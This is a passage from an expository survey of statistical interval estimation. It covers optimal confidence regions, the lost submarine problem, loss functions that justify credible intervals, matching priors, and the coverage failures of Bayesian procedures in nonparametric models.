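Schafer and Stark (2007), in *Constructing Confidence Regions of Optimal Expected Size*, require 95% coverage at every θ, as Pratt did, but let the penalty for including a false value depend on the true value. For example, if θ is positive, the penalty can be larger for including a negative value than for including a false positive one. The resulting intervals may be longer than usual but are more likely to contain only values with the same sign as θ.

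The total loss is still a sum of penalties, one for each value in the set, so the problem splits into separate tests, as it did for Pratt.

Squared length does not split up in this way. By the same argument that gave Pratt's identity, the expected squared length is a double integral,

E_θ[length²] = ∫∫ P_θ(C(X) contains both t and u) dt du.

Under the squared-length criterion, the penalty for including t depends on which other values the interval contains. If the interval after data x has length L(x), adding a small piece around t increases the squared length by about 2L(x) times the length of that piece.

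Pratt's test of t rejects when m(x)/f(x | t) is too large, where m is again the prior predictive density. For squared length, the test rejects when m(x)L(x)/f(x | t) is too large, where L(x) is the length of the finished interval and so depends on all the other tests. If every test in a collection follows this rule, with L(x) calculated from that same collection, the collection is optimal because squaring is convex. Finding such a collection generally requires a numerical search over all the tests at once.

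The variance argument applies here too. Under a normal prior, Pratt's interval gets much longer after a surprising measurement. Minimising average squared length instead would give intervals whose lengths vary less but are greater on average.

### The lost submarine

We can work out the answers to one well-known problem by hand. A submarine 2 units long lies on the seabed, with a hatch in the middle, at position θ. Two bubbles rise from points along its length that are independent and uniformly distributed between θ − 1 and θ + 1. A rescue crew wants a 50% interval for the position of the hatch.

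Let v be the distance between the bubbles. Both bubbles lie within 1 unit of the hatch, so the hatch must be within 1 − v/2 of their midpoint. If the bubbles are 1.8 units apart, the hatch is within 0.1 units of the midpoint. If they come up at the same place, the hatch could be up to 1 unit away in either direction. With a flat prior, the posterior is uniform over the range of possible hatch positions.

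Morey and colleagues use this problem to argue against confidence intervals. The interval between the two bubbles is a 50% confidence interval, because the bubbles are on opposite sides of the hatch half the time. It gets shorter as the bubbles get closer together, even though closer bubbles give less information about where the hatch is. When the bubbles are more than 1 unit apart, the interval is certain to contain the hatch. Its length is therefore a bad guide to precision, and 50% is often a bad guide to how likely a particular interval is to contain the hatch.

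In the blog discussion, one commenter called the example a straw man, because no sane person would use such an interval. One of the paper's authors replied that the problem dates to a 1939 article by B. L. Welch, a frequentist, and that the definition of a confidence interval does not exclude bad intervals like this one.

Almudevar (2026) argues in *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem* that the crew must first decide what the interval is for. If they will make a single attempt at the midpoint, they don't need an interval. If they will search an interval from end to end, they may want to minimise its expected length while keeping a 50% chance of success.

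Almudevar considers intervals that extend a distance b(v) on either side of the midpoint. Coverage is then the same for every θ. Given v, it is b(v)/(1 − v/2), as long as the interval stays within the possible range. The distance v has density (2 − v)/2, and multiplying the two gives simply b(v). The coverage requirement is therefore

∫₀² b(v) dv = 1/2,

and the expected length is

∫₀² (2 − v) b(v) dv.

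Each unit of b(v) adds the same amount to coverage at every v, but adds less to the expected length when v is large. The best plan therefore sets b(v) to its permitted maximum at large distances and to zero at small ones. The crew searches the entire possible range, and is certain to find the hatch, if the bubbles are more than 0.586 apart, and does not search if they are closer.

Almudevar also considers a crew that cares about length only when the interval contains the hatch. For this crew, the best interval extends 0.293 on either side of the midpoint, or to the limits of the possible range if those are closer.

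Almudevar does not consider squared length, but the same method works. The expected squared length is 2∫₀² (2 − v) b(v)² dv. Setting the marginal cost equal at every distance gives

b(v) = c/(2 − v), but never more than 1 − v/2,

and the coverage requirement makes c about 0.37. The interval covers the entire possible range when the bubbles are more than about 1.14 apart, and shrinks gradually to 0.19 on either side as the distance falls to zero.

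These formulas give the following coverage at four distances. Here the interval between the bubbles is cut off at the limits of the possible range, as Almudevar recommends for any interval that contains impossible values.

| Distance between bubbles | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest expected length | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Smallest expected squared length | 19% | 33% | 75% | 100% |
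| Smallest expected length when correct | 29% | 39% | 59% | 100% |
| Between the bubbles | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% credible interval | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All five procedures have 50% coverage overall. The table below gives their averages, which are also calculated from the formulas and not taken from Almudevar. The last column counts the length as zero when the interval misses the true value.

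| Procedure | Expected length | Expected squared length | Expected length when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest expected length | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Smallest expected squared length | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Smallest expected length when correct | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Between the bubbles | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% credible interval | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A different procedure is best on each criterion, and the credible interval is best on none. Even the interval that Morey and colleagues ridicule does better than the credible interval on the first two once we remove the impossible values. But the credible interval meets the stricter condition of having 50% coverage for every distance between the bubbles. Among procedures that meet this condition, it is best on all three criteria, because for any given distance no shorter interval has a 50% chance of containing the hatch.

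The plan with the smallest expected length is also a Bayes procedure, even though a Bayesian might object that the crew has already seen the bubbles and should not care what it would have done at other distances. Suppose the prior is flat, each unit searched adds 1 to the loss, and failing to find the hatch adds κ. The expected loss is then smallest if the crew searches the whole possible range when it is shorter than κ and does not search otherwise. A κ of about 1.41 gives exactly the plan above.

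That plan could make sense for a rescue service with limited resources and many accidents, but it is a poor way to tell anyone where the hatch might be, because it reports nothing in half of all cases. Almudevar sees the variety of intervals as an advantage, since different purposes need different ones, and regards choosing the loss function carefully as perhaps the most important part of the problem. This is a good answer for a crew that can assign a definite loss to searching. Many scientists who report intervals are only summarising what they have learned, and have no such loss to put into the calculation.

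### Losses that lead to the usual intervals

Bayesian textbooks describe several kinds of credible interval, often without a loss function to justify them. Rice and colleagues show which losses lead to which intervals. The table shows the intervals that three of these losses give for Jaynes's failure times with the flat prior. The weights in the losses give the first two intervals 90% posterior probability. They extend the third 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean, as a 90% interval would for a normal posterior.

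| Loss | Best interval | Result for failures at 12, 14 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, plus a fixed penalty for a miss | Values with the highest posterior density | 11.23 to 12.00 |
| Length, plus a penalty proportional to the distance of the miss | Between two posterior quantiles, with equal probability in each tail | 11.00 to 11.98 |
| Half-length, plus squared distance from θ to the centre divided by half-length | Posterior mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 11.12 to 12.22 |

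All three intervals come from the same posterior, and each is Bayes-optimal under its own loss. But the second leaves out 12, where the posterior density is highest, and the third includes values above 12, which are impossible. The third interval has a milder form of the fault that Jaynes found in the confidence interval. A Bayes procedure doesn't prevent this fault here because the third loss has no extra penalty for including impossible values.

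The loss in the second row is essentially one that Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For a 95% interval it equals

length + 40 × (distance from θ to the nearest end, if the interval misses).

Raising the lower end by a small amount ε shortens the interval by ε, but if θ lies below the interval, the penalty rises by 40ε. The two effects balance when the probability that θ lies below the interval is 1/40, or 2.5%. The same argument applies to the upper end, so the interval is equal-tailed.

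This loss also avoids the 1993 paradox. When the posterior is more spread out, misses tend to be larger, so the expected penalty grows with the length. For a normal posterior, the mean plus or minus 1.96s (the standard 95% credible interval) is Bayes-optimal for every s. This result uses an ordinary loss function, with no separate requirement about coverage or posterior probability.

### The shortest interval has no general loss

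For a skewed posterior, the shortest 95% interval differs from the equal-tailed one. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that, for several broad classes of distributions, no single loss function leads to the shortest interval for every distribution in the class. Such a function would depend on the interval and the true value, and its expected value would be lowest only when someone reports the shortest interval with at least the stated probability.

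One of their examples, which builds on earlier work by Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash, shows why. Distribution A has 95% of its probability spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 5% evenly between 2 and 5, so its shortest 95% interval is 0 to 1. Distribution B has 95% spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the other 5% evenly between 2 and 5, so its shortest 95% interval is 0 to 2.

If the two are mixed with weight 1% on B, the interval from 0 to 1 has a probability of only 94.5%, so the shortest 95% interval is 0 to 2. The same is true for any positive weight on B, however small. A suitable loss function would therefore have to favour 0 to 1 when the weight is zero and 0 to 2 for any weight above zero.

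No loss function can reproduce the sudden change that the 95% requirement creates, because the expected loss of each interval changes gradually with the weight on B. If 0 to 1 is strictly better under A, it is still better when the weight on B is small enough.

Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to other classes. One contains all distributions on the whole numbers from 0 upwards that have a single peak at a given number that is 1 or higher. Another contains mixtures of shifted and rescaled copies of certain distributions with gaps. They leave open whether a suitable loss exists for mixtures of normal distributions. For a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the shortest and equal-tailed intervals are the same, so Winkler's loss works for both.

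Another criterion is to fix the interval's length in advance and maximise the probability that it contains the true value, as a search team with limited fuel might do. The loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and Brehmer and Gneiting prove that this is essentially the only loss that works for this purpose.

Bayesians often recommend reporting the shortest set with 95% posterior probability. Brehmer and Gneiting's theorem implies that no single loss function can justify this as a general rule for intervals. The rule is optimal only if we also require every interval to have 95% posterior probability. A Bayesian may have good reasons for this requirement, such as giving readers a number that means the same thing in every report, but those reasons do not come from minimising expected loss.

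Askanazi and colleagues show how the rule can arise instead from a game in which a forecaster chooses an interval and an adversary chooses the penalty for missing. If the interval's posterior probability is below 95%, the adversary makes the penalty infinite. If it is above 95%, the adversary sets the penalty to zero, so the forecaster gains nothing from the extra length. The forecaster's best choice is therefore the shortest interval with exactly 95% probability. But this makes an interval with 94.9% probability infinitely worse than one with 95%, which Askanazi and colleagues consider unreasonably harsh.

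The theorem does not exclude a suitable loss in a particular problem, because a given model and prior may produce a much narrower class of posteriors than the one used in the proof. In Jaynes's problem, the posteriors are all shifted copies of one exponential distribution, so a loss equal to length plus a penalty of about 3.33 for a miss gives the shortest 90% interval after every sample. In the normal example, a fixed penalty fails when s varies, but Winkler's loss works. Anyone who calls a credible interval Bayes-optimal therefore needs to name the loss and check that it works for every posterior that could arise.

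For skewed distributions, minimizing Winkler's loss may not give the shortest interval. Askanazi and colleagues give an example with a beta distribution whose density is highest at 0 and falls towards 1. The shortest 75% interval is 0.13 long and has an expected loss of 0.29. An interval that is 0.19 long and has only a 70% probability of containing the outcome has a lower expected loss, 0.26, because it is closer to the two quantiles that minimize the expected loss.

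For these reasons, Askanazi and colleagues suggest giving up interval forecasts and reporting the whole distribution. A suitable loss for this is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecaster gave to the true value, because the forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting exactly the distribution they believe. Loredo takes a similar view of Jaynes's problem, treating the posterior as the full inference about θ and the interval from 11.23 to 12 as one way to summarise it.

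## The search for priors that deliver frequentist properties, 1958 to the 2020s

Pratt started with a prior and worked out the best procedure for it. Many statisticians have instead picked a frequentist property, such as 95% coverage, and looked for a prior whose Bayes procedure has it. Whether such a prior exists depends on the property. If one always existed, a Bayesian could satisfy any frequentist by choosing the right prior.

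### Unbiased estimates

An estimate is unbiased if, for every θ, it equals θ on average over the data that θ could produce. Under squared error, no proper prior gives an unbiased Bayes estimate, except in problems where the estimate is always exactly right.

The proof takes a few lines. Draw θ from the prior, let δ be the Bayes estimate, and suppose that both have a finite mean square. We can average the product θδ in two ways. If we first hold θ fixed, δ averages θ because it is unbiased, so E[θδ] = E[θ²]. If we first hold the data fixed, θ averages its posterior mean, which is δ, so E[θδ] = E[δ²]. Therefore

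E[(δ − θ)²] = E[δ²] − 2E[θδ] + E[θ²] = 0.

The left-hand side is the Bayes risk.

The theorem appeared in a textbook by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick. Peter Bickel and Blackwell, in *A Note on Bayes Estimates*, extended it to other losses and gave counterexamples where it fails. In *A Note on Unbiased Bayes Estimates* (1988), Bickel and Colin Mallows assumed only that θ has a finite mean or is never negative, instead of requiring finite mean squares. Siamak Noorbaloochi and Glen Meeden, in *On Being Bayes and Unbiasedness* (2018), describe the two ways of averaging as a pair of adjoint linear operators, which is the symmetry the proof uses.

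For every θ, an unbiased estimate equals θ on average over repeated data sets. A Bayes estimate is right on average over the values of θ that could have produced a given data set. In the normal example with prior variance 1, the values of θ that produce a measurement of 2 average 1, so the unbiased estimate of 2 is too high. But when θ is 2, the Bayes estimate X/2 averages 1, which is too low.

The estimate X/16 of a success probability illustrates the exception. The prior that makes it Bayes puts all its weight on 0 and 1. Under that prior, all 16 trials have the same result, so X/16 always equals the true probability.

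The theorem does not cover improper priors because the averages in its proof are infinite. With a flat prior, X is an unbiased generalized Bayes estimate of a normal mean. Similarly, if a device's lifetime has an exponential distribution with mean θ, one observed lifetime is an unbiased estimate of θ and also the posterior mean under the improper prior 1/θ².

Consonni and Veronese (1993), in *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors*, argue that examples like the second are not real exceptions. The weighting 1/θ² has an infinite total near zero but a finite total above any positive number. If we treat it as a limit of proper priors, all the probability ends up arbitrarily close to zero, where the lifetime and its mean are almost equal. The normal mean is different because the measurement error has the same spread whatever θ is.

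Unbiasedness sometimes matters for fairness. *Single Observation Unbiased Priors* considers corrections to census counts that governments use to distribute benefits, where a foreseeable bias may be harder to defend than a random error that averages to zero. It therefore looks for priors that make the posterior mean unbiased. Since populations are never negative, Bickel and Mallows's version of the theorem implies that any such prior is improper, unless the data determine the population exactly.

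### Exact coverage for one parameter

Coverage is less demanding, since the flat prior already gives exact coverage for a normal mean. In 1958 the British statistician Dennis Lindley worked out when posterior and confidence bounds agree at every level, for a single parameter and a single summary of the data.

Let F(x; θ) be the probability of a measurement no higher than x, and suppose that it falls as θ rises. The 95% lower confidence bound is the value of θ at which F(x; θ) is 95%. For the posterior to give the same bound at every level, the posterior probability that the parameter exceeds θ must equal F(x; θ). Differentiating both with respect to θ gives

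−∂F/∂θ = π(θ) f(x | θ)/m(x).

Since f is ∂F/∂x, we can rearrange this as

−(∂F/∂θ)/(∂F/∂x) = π(θ)/m(x).

The left-hand side is the rate at which x must rise with θ to keep F constant, so m(x)dx = π(θ)dθ along a curve of constant F. If M and Π are the integrals of m and π, the difference M(x) − Π(θ) stays constant along the curve, so F depends only on that difference. After a change of scale, the measurement is therefore the parameter plus an error whose distribution does not depend on the parameter. This is a location model, and the matching prior is flat on the new scale.

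Exponential lifetimes pass this test, because the logarithm of a lifetime is log θ plus an error with a fixed distribution. The matching prior is flat in log θ, which is a weighting of 1/θ. After one lifetime of 10 hours, the 95% lower bound on θ is 3.3 hours by either method. Under the weighting 1/θ², which made the estimate unbiased, the 95% posterior bound is 2.1 hours and its coverage is 99%. The weighting 1/θ gives exact coverage but an infinite posterior mean after one lifetime, so a statistician who wants both exact coverage and an unbiased estimate would need two priors.

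Both priors are improper. Müller and Norets (2016), in *Coverage Inducing Priors in Nonstandard Inference Problems*, cite V. M. Joshi's 1974 result that no proper prior can give one-sided intervals exact coverage when the parameter's range is unbounded.

### Jeffreys's prior and large samples

Most models are not location models, so statisticians looked for priors that match approximately. B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers found the main result for one parameter in 1963. It uses the Fisher information i(θ), which measures how sharply one observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. With n observations, the usual estimate has variance of about 1/(n i(θ)). The physicist Harold Jeffreys had proposed a prior proportional to the square root of i(θ), but his reason was that it gives the same answers whatever scale we use for θ.

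Reid's *Distributions for Parameters* gives the modern form of the result. Under ordinary priors, the coverage of a one-sided posterior bound differs from its stated level by order 1/√n. Jeffreys's prior is the only one that reduces this error to order 1/n.

The reason can be seen by stretching the scale of θ so that the information is 1 everywhere. The estimate then has a standard deviation of about 1/√n at every parameter value, so to this accuracy the problem behaves like a location model, for which a flat prior gives the correct coverage. A flat prior on the stretched scale is √i(θ) on the original one. Any other prior slopes somewhere on the stretched scale. The slope shifts the posterior by an amount of order 1/n, or about 1/√n standard deviations, which changes the coverage by order 1/√n.

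For exponential lifetimes with mean θ, Jeffreys's prior is 1/θ, and posterior probability matches frequentist coverage exactly. Under the prior 1/θ², the coverage of the 95% lower bound for θ is 99.1% with one lifetime, 97.3% with 10 and 95.9% with 100.

Coverage is less reliable for counts, because it jumps as the success probability changes. The interval mentioned earlier, whose coverage falls to 88.4% with 50 trials, comes from Jeffreys's prior. Bayarri and Berger explain that it also includes an adjustment for samples with no successes or no failures. Without the adjustment, coverage would be zero at success probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, because an equal-tailed interval always excludes those two values.

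Reducing the error below order 1/n generally requires a prior that depends on the data. Reid, who worked on this result with Donald Fraser and others, concludes that posterior statements from such a "prior" mean nothing beyond their behaviour as confidence limits.

### A different prior for each question

In a model with several parameters, a prior that matches frequentist coverage for one quantity may fail badly for another. The 100 normal means are an extreme case. The flat prior gives exact coverage for each mean separately, but not for the sum of their squares, ‖θ‖². If the true sum is 100, the flat prior's 95% lower bound for it is about 248 after typical data, and the bound's coverage is practically zero.

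Reid gives a condition that explains the conflict. Suppose the entries linking the parameter of interest to the other parameters in the Fisher information matrix are zero. A prior then matches to order 1/n if it is the square root of the information about the parameter of interest, multiplied by any function of the others. For ‖θ‖, this condition leads to a prior that is flat in the distance from zero, so its density over the 100 means falls off like 1/‖θ‖⁹⁹.

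That prior corrects the bound on the sum of squares but makes the intervals for single means unreliable. If one mean is 10 and the other 99 are 0, the posterior for the large mean is centred near 5, and its 95% interval rarely contains 10.

Sometimes one prior gives exact coverage for more than one parameter. For a normal sample with unknown mean and standard deviation σ, the prior 1/σ does this for both. Jeffreys's formula for several parameters, which uses the determinant of the information matrix, gives 1/σ² instead. With two measurements, the resulting 95% interval for the mean contains the true value only 80% of the time.

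Bayarri and Berger accept that a good default prior depends on which quantity the statistician wants to learn about. This is awkward for a Bayesian who treats the prior as a state of belief, because someone's opinion about 100 means should not change when they are asked about the sum of the squared means instead of the first mean.

### Fraser's attack and a Bayesian reply

Lindley took the 1958 theorem as an argument against confidence distributions, because outside location models no prior could produce them. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, replied that the theorem counts equally against the posterior.

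Fraser's main point is that Bayes's theorem needs two distributions, one for θ and one for the data given θ. If θ came from a random source with a known distribution, Fraser accepts the posterior as ordinary probability. But if the prior is only a mathematical device, the theorem "produces no probabilities". Fraser therefore proposes to test a posterior by checking how often statements based on it are true. Suppose the posterior gives θ a 95% probability of lying above a certain bound. Because the true θ was fixed before the data were observed, we can calculate, for each value of θ, how often it would lie above the bound. In location models it does so 95% of the time. In other models, Fraser argues, the posterior only approximates confidence, and the approximation can be poor when the model is strongly curved or has many parameters.

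The gap can be very large when a parameter has a known limit. Suppose a normal mean θ cannot be negative and has a flat prior over the values from 0 upwards. With one measurement of variance 1, the 95% lower bound is always above 0, so its coverage is 0% when θ is 0. Coverage is 67% when θ is 0.1, 93% at 0.5 and about 95% at 1. If θ is the strength of a possible signal from a new particle, a physicist using this bound would report a signal every time, even when there is none.

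In one of the four discussions the journal published of Fraser's article, *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, Robert (2011) rejects coverage as a test of Bayesian intervals. Robert argues that a credible interval is correct relative to its posterior and is not meant to contain θ 95% of the time when θ is fixed. On this view, the prior is a reference measure that makes probability statements possible, so it does not need to describe how θ arose. Robert regards the agreement in location models as a coincidence and is untroubled by unusual coverage near a limit, because the posterior correctly excludes values of θ beyond that limit. Robert also notes that frequentist optimality has oddities, such as good confidence procedures that sometimes report an empty set.

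Some Bayesians take the test more seriously. Bayarri and Berger write that if a Bayesian's 90% intervals contained the true values only about 70% of the time, "something would be seriously wrong". But they mean the success rate over a series of real problems, so a failure at one unlikely θ would worry them much less than it worries Fraser.

Robert's reply works well for a prior that expresses someone's beliefs. A physicist who is sure the signal is not exactly zero has no reason to care about coverage at zero. The reply is much less convincing for a default prior. If nobody believes the prior and the intervals lack coverage, a reader has no clear way to interpret the 95% level.

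### Matching at a single level

Lindley required agreement at every level at once. A statistician who wants only one 95% set needs only a prior under which a chosen rule for constructing credible sets gives a 95% credible set that is also a 95% confidence set. Müller and Norets proved that if θ has finitely many possible values, such a prior exists for any rule whose coverage changes continuously with the prior.

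The proof adjusts the prior towards the values that the sets miss too often. For a prior with weights π₁, …, πₘ, let zⱼ be the probability that the set misses θⱼ, minus 5%. Credible sets miss 5% of the time on average over their own prior, so

π₁z₁ + … + πₘzₘ = 0.

Adding the excess zⱼ to each weight πⱼ where zⱼ is positive, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1, is a continuous map from priors to priors. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves at least one prior unchanged. Let c be the sum of the positive excesses at that prior. Rescaling can restore the original weights only if each one grew in proportion to its size, so zⱼ = cπⱼ wherever πⱼ is positive. If c were above zero, the sum in the equation would be c(π₁² + … + πₘ²), which is positive, so the equation would fail. Therefore c is zero, and no value has a miss rate above 5%.

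Economists use the same argument to prove that market prices can balance supply and demand. The weights correspond to prices and the excess miss rates to excess demand.

Müller and Norets also prove that, under a mild condition on the data, their shortest credible sets have exactly 95% coverage at every θ, and that no other confidence procedure gives sets that are never longer and sometimes shorter. These sets are 95% credible under a prior determined by the coverage requirement, whereas Pratt's method lets the user choose the prior but produces sets that are not 95% credible under it.

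The proof also suggests a way to compute the prior by starting from any weights and repeatedly raising them where coverage is too low. Müller and Norets have no guarantee that this converges, but it did so quickly in their examples. In one, they estimated the date and size of a shift in the growth of US labour productivity. They divided the possible combinations of date and size into 168,000 small rectangles and obtained coverage between 94.8% and 95.2% everywhere.

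In another example, Müller and Norets studied how long shocks to exchange rates last. A parameter called the autoregressive root equals 1 if shocks never fade and is lower if they do. The matching prior puts most weight near 1 because the usual estimate tends to be too low, not because they expected permanent shocks. Even with this prior, the 95% intervals for all nine exchange rates in the study excluded 1.

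### Continuous parameters

In *Existence of Matching Priors on Compact Spaces* (2020), Duanmu, Roy and Smith extended the theorem to continuous parameters with a compact range, using the kind of infinitesimal methods that Duanmu and Roy had applied to admissibility. Their basic theorem assumes that the chance of the set excluding any given θ varies continuously with the data and the prior. They measure the distance between two priors by how far, on average, probability must move to turn one into the other.

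They warn that the most familiar credible sets fail this condition. One example uses posterior densities on the interval from 0 to 2π that are proportional to 2 + c sin θ. The 50% set of highest density is the left half of the interval when c is slightly above zero and the right half when c is slightly below zero, so two almost identical posteriors can give sets with almost nothing in common.

The radius of a credible ball, which extends equally far from the posterior mean in every direction, can also jump. Suppose that most of a posterior lies within 0.1 of zero and the rest is split evenly between two regions, one on each side, more than 10 units away. When the distant share rises past 5%, the radius of the 95% ball jumps from about 0.1 to more than 10.

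To get round this, Duanmu and colleagues always include values well inside the ball, but include values near the edge with a probability that falls gradually to zero. They also average over a narrow range of credibility levels. The resulting sets can be as close as we like to ordinary credible balls. They prove that a matching prior exists for these sets under conditions on the model.

An existence result means little if the recipe can be chosen freely. The earlier trivial procedure of rolling a twenty-sided die, for example, has 95% coverage and 95% posterior probability under every prior. The theorems are useful because they apply to recipes that someone might want to use.

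### One toss of a coin

Duanmu and colleagues give an example simple enough to check by hand. A coin has an unknown probability θ of heads, and we toss it once. For a level of 1 − α, report

[0, 1 − α) after tails and (α, 1] after heads.

The prior gives probability 1/2 to θ = α and 1/2 to θ = 1 − α.

Take α = 0.05. The prior then allows only two coins, one with a 5% chance of heads and one with a 95% chance. After tails, the posterior probability of the first coin is

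(0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%.

The set [0, 0.95) contains 0.05 but not 0.95, so its posterior probability is exactly 95%. The same holds after heads, by symmetry.

We have to check coverage at every possible θ. If θ is at most 0.05, only the set after tails contains it, and tails has probability at least 95%. The same holds for heads if θ is at least 0.95. Both sets contain every value in between. Coverage is therefore at least 95% everywhere, and the prior matches.

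As an opinion about a coin, this prior is absurd. It rules out a fair coin, although both of the reported sets contain θ = 0.5. It also changes when we ask for a different level or plan a second toss:

| Number of tosses | Level | Matching prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% each on 0.10 and 0.90 |
| 1 | 95% | 50% each on 0.05 and 0.95 |
| 2 | 95% | 13.5% each on 0.025 and 0.975; 36.5% each on 0.224 and 0.776 |

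The last row follows from a formula that Duanmu and colleagues derive for two tosses. With three or more tosses, their sets have more than one matching prior. The prior can also depend on the type of set. Müller and Norets note that sets for predicting a future observation may need a different prior from sets for the parameter.

Like the binomial minimax prior, this prior depends on the planned number of tosses because the statistician worked backwards from a desired property. Someone's beliefs about the coin should not depend on that number, or on whether they will report a 90% or a 95% set. So finding a prior that makes a procedure Bayesian does not show that someone who uses the procedure reasons as a Bayesian.

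### The objective Bayesian defence

Objective Bayesians, who use standard priors in place of personal ones, have good answers to the complaint that nobody believes their priors. Bayarri and Berger point out that nobody has a complete prior. Specifying one for a single normal mean would require infinitely many judgements, such as the probability that the mean lies below each rational number. In practice people make a few judgements and fill in the rest by convention. Checking coverage can show whether the conventional part does any harm.

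The method also works well in practice. Bayarri and Berger describe a doctor who wants the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. This probability depends on how common the disease is and on how often the test is positive in people with and without it. The doctor estimates each of these three rates from a sample of 20 people. A Bayesian can give each rate Jeffreys's prior, simulate from the posterior and read off a 95% interval for the probability. In one simulated case, with half the population ill and a test that is right 90% of the time, these intervals missed the true value 2.8% of the time on one side and 2.4% on the other. Intervals from a standard method based on log odds missed it 0.04% of the time on one side and 4.4% on the other. The Bayesian intervals were also shorter on average.

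A matching prior also protects against recognizable subclasses, the problem Loredo found in the confidence interval for failure times. Suppose that, within some group of data sets, a 95% credible set had coverage below 95% at every θ. Its success rate within the group, averaged over the prior, would then also be below 95%. But the set has 95% posterior probability after every data set in the group, so the average must be exactly 95%. No such group can exist, provided the prior is proper and gives the group a positive probability. The proof holds whether or not anyone believes the prior, so a frequentist can use it too.

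Reid quotes the weakest of several positions that Berger set out in 2006, that objective Bayesian analysis is a collection of "ad hoc but useful" methods. Matching priors fit that description well. They produce sets that have good coverage and are also sensible given the observed data, which is a better guarantee than coverage alone.

But this defence covers only sets whose coverage someone has checked, while Bayesians usually want to use the same posterior for other questions. In the coin example, [0, 0.95) is a reasonable set to report after one toss lands tails. The posterior behind it also gives zero probability to any chance of heads between 0.05 and 0.95, so a gambler who set odds by it would stake any amount on the coin being unfair.

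## Models too large for the prior to be forgotten, 1986 onwards

Many people who use Bayesian methods never look for a matching prior, because in a model with a few parameters and plenty of data, almost any prior gives credible sets with roughly the right coverage. But when the unknown is a function, the prior can keep affecting the answer no matter how much data there is.

### When data swamp the prior

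If θ is 3 in the earlier normal-mean example, where the prior variance is 1, the 95% credible interval from a single measurement covers θ only 41% of the time. Coverage rises to 86% with 10 measurements, 94% with 100 and 94.9% with 1,000. The prior affects the posterior mean as much as one extra measurement of 0 would, so its influence shrinks as real measurements accumulate.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalises this example. Its main conditions are:

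- The data are independent draws from a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, and the true value θ₀ lies inside the parameter's range.
- The model changes smoothly with θ near θ₀, and the Fisher information there is positive (with several parameters, the information matrix has an inverse).
- Enough data can distinguish θ₀ from any value that is not close to it.
- The prior density is continuous and positive at θ₀.

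As the number of observations n grows, the posterior then approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/(n i(θ₀)), centred on an efficient estimate such as the maximum-likelihood estimate. That estimate has almost the same variance around θ₀, so the 95% credible interval nearly coincides with the usual confidence interval and has nearly 95% coverage. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, point out that all Bayesian procedures then agree with each other and with efficient frequentist methods.

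The first condition fails if the number of unknowns grows with the data. If we measure each of 100 means once, we learn little about them by adding another mean and measuring it. Estimating a curve is similar, because however many measurements we have, they barely constrain its finer details.

### Bayes estimates that never reach the truth

A posterior is consistent if it concentrates around the true value as data accumulate. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, this happens for every parameter value outside a set with prior probability zero. In large models, this set can contain many values that nobody meant to rule out.

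Ritov and colleagues illustrate this with a prior that draws a set of means from a normal distribution with a random standard deviation. They consider the ratio of the average fourth power of the means' deviations to the square of their variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for an even spread over an interval. The prior probability of a ratio below 2.5 is 82% with 5 means, 27% with 50 and 0.25% with 500. With 500 means, a statistician who chose the normal distribution for convenience has therefore all but ruled out an even spread.

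Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, found that Bayes estimates can be inconsistent in a familiar problem, estimating the centre θ of a distribution of unknown shape. Each observation is θ plus an error. In the version that the blog post *The second coming of Cauchy* describes, θ has a normal prior and the error distribution has a Dirichlet process prior centred on the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution over distributions, and statisticians like it because it does not commit them to a particular shape.

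Under this prior, each new error is either an exact repeat of an earlier error or a fresh draw from the Cauchy distribution. If the data contain no repeats, the posterior for θ is the same as if the errors were known to be Cauchy. Suppose θ is really 0 and the errors fall close to −3 or 3 with equal probability. The Cauchy likelihood is highest near θ = −2.83 and 2.83, so the posterior concentrates near whichever value has more observations on its side so far. It switches sides from time to time but never settles at 0.

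Diaconis and Freedman conclude that even the Dirichlet prior can lead to inconsistent estimates "if used too aggressively". Widening a prior does not reliably help, because mixing a consistent prior with a single extra distribution can make it inconsistent (*On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, Freedman and Diaconis, 1983). *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studies a regression with many yes-or-no covariates. A mixture of normal priors was consistent for every regression function, but replacing the normal priors with flat ones usually made the estimates inconsistent.

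### Cox's theorem on coverage

A consistent posterior can still give misleading credible sets. Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, studied n noisy measurements of a smooth curve at equally spaced points. The prior for the curve is Gaussian, and in one simple case the curve's slope follows a Brownian path. The 95% credible region contains every curve within a certain distance of the posterior mean, measured by the average squared difference.

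Cox proved that, for almost every curve drawn from the prior, the coverage of this region falls below any positive number, however small, at infinitely many sample sizes. Yet coverage tends to be higher than 95%. Cox had hoped to show that coverage approaches 95%, but reported in an early version, *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Non-Parametric Regression* (1986), that this was false "in about the worst possible way".

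The cause is bias from the prior, which smooths away real detail. This bias and the noise in the data together separate the posterior mean from the true curve. In a model with a fixed number of parameters, the bias becomes negligible compared with the noise as the sample size n grows, but for a curve both shrink at the same rate. The size of the credible region allows for the average bias over the prior, but the bias for any particular curve drifts above and below that average as n grows. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the excess over the average eventually passes any multiple of the posterior's spread.

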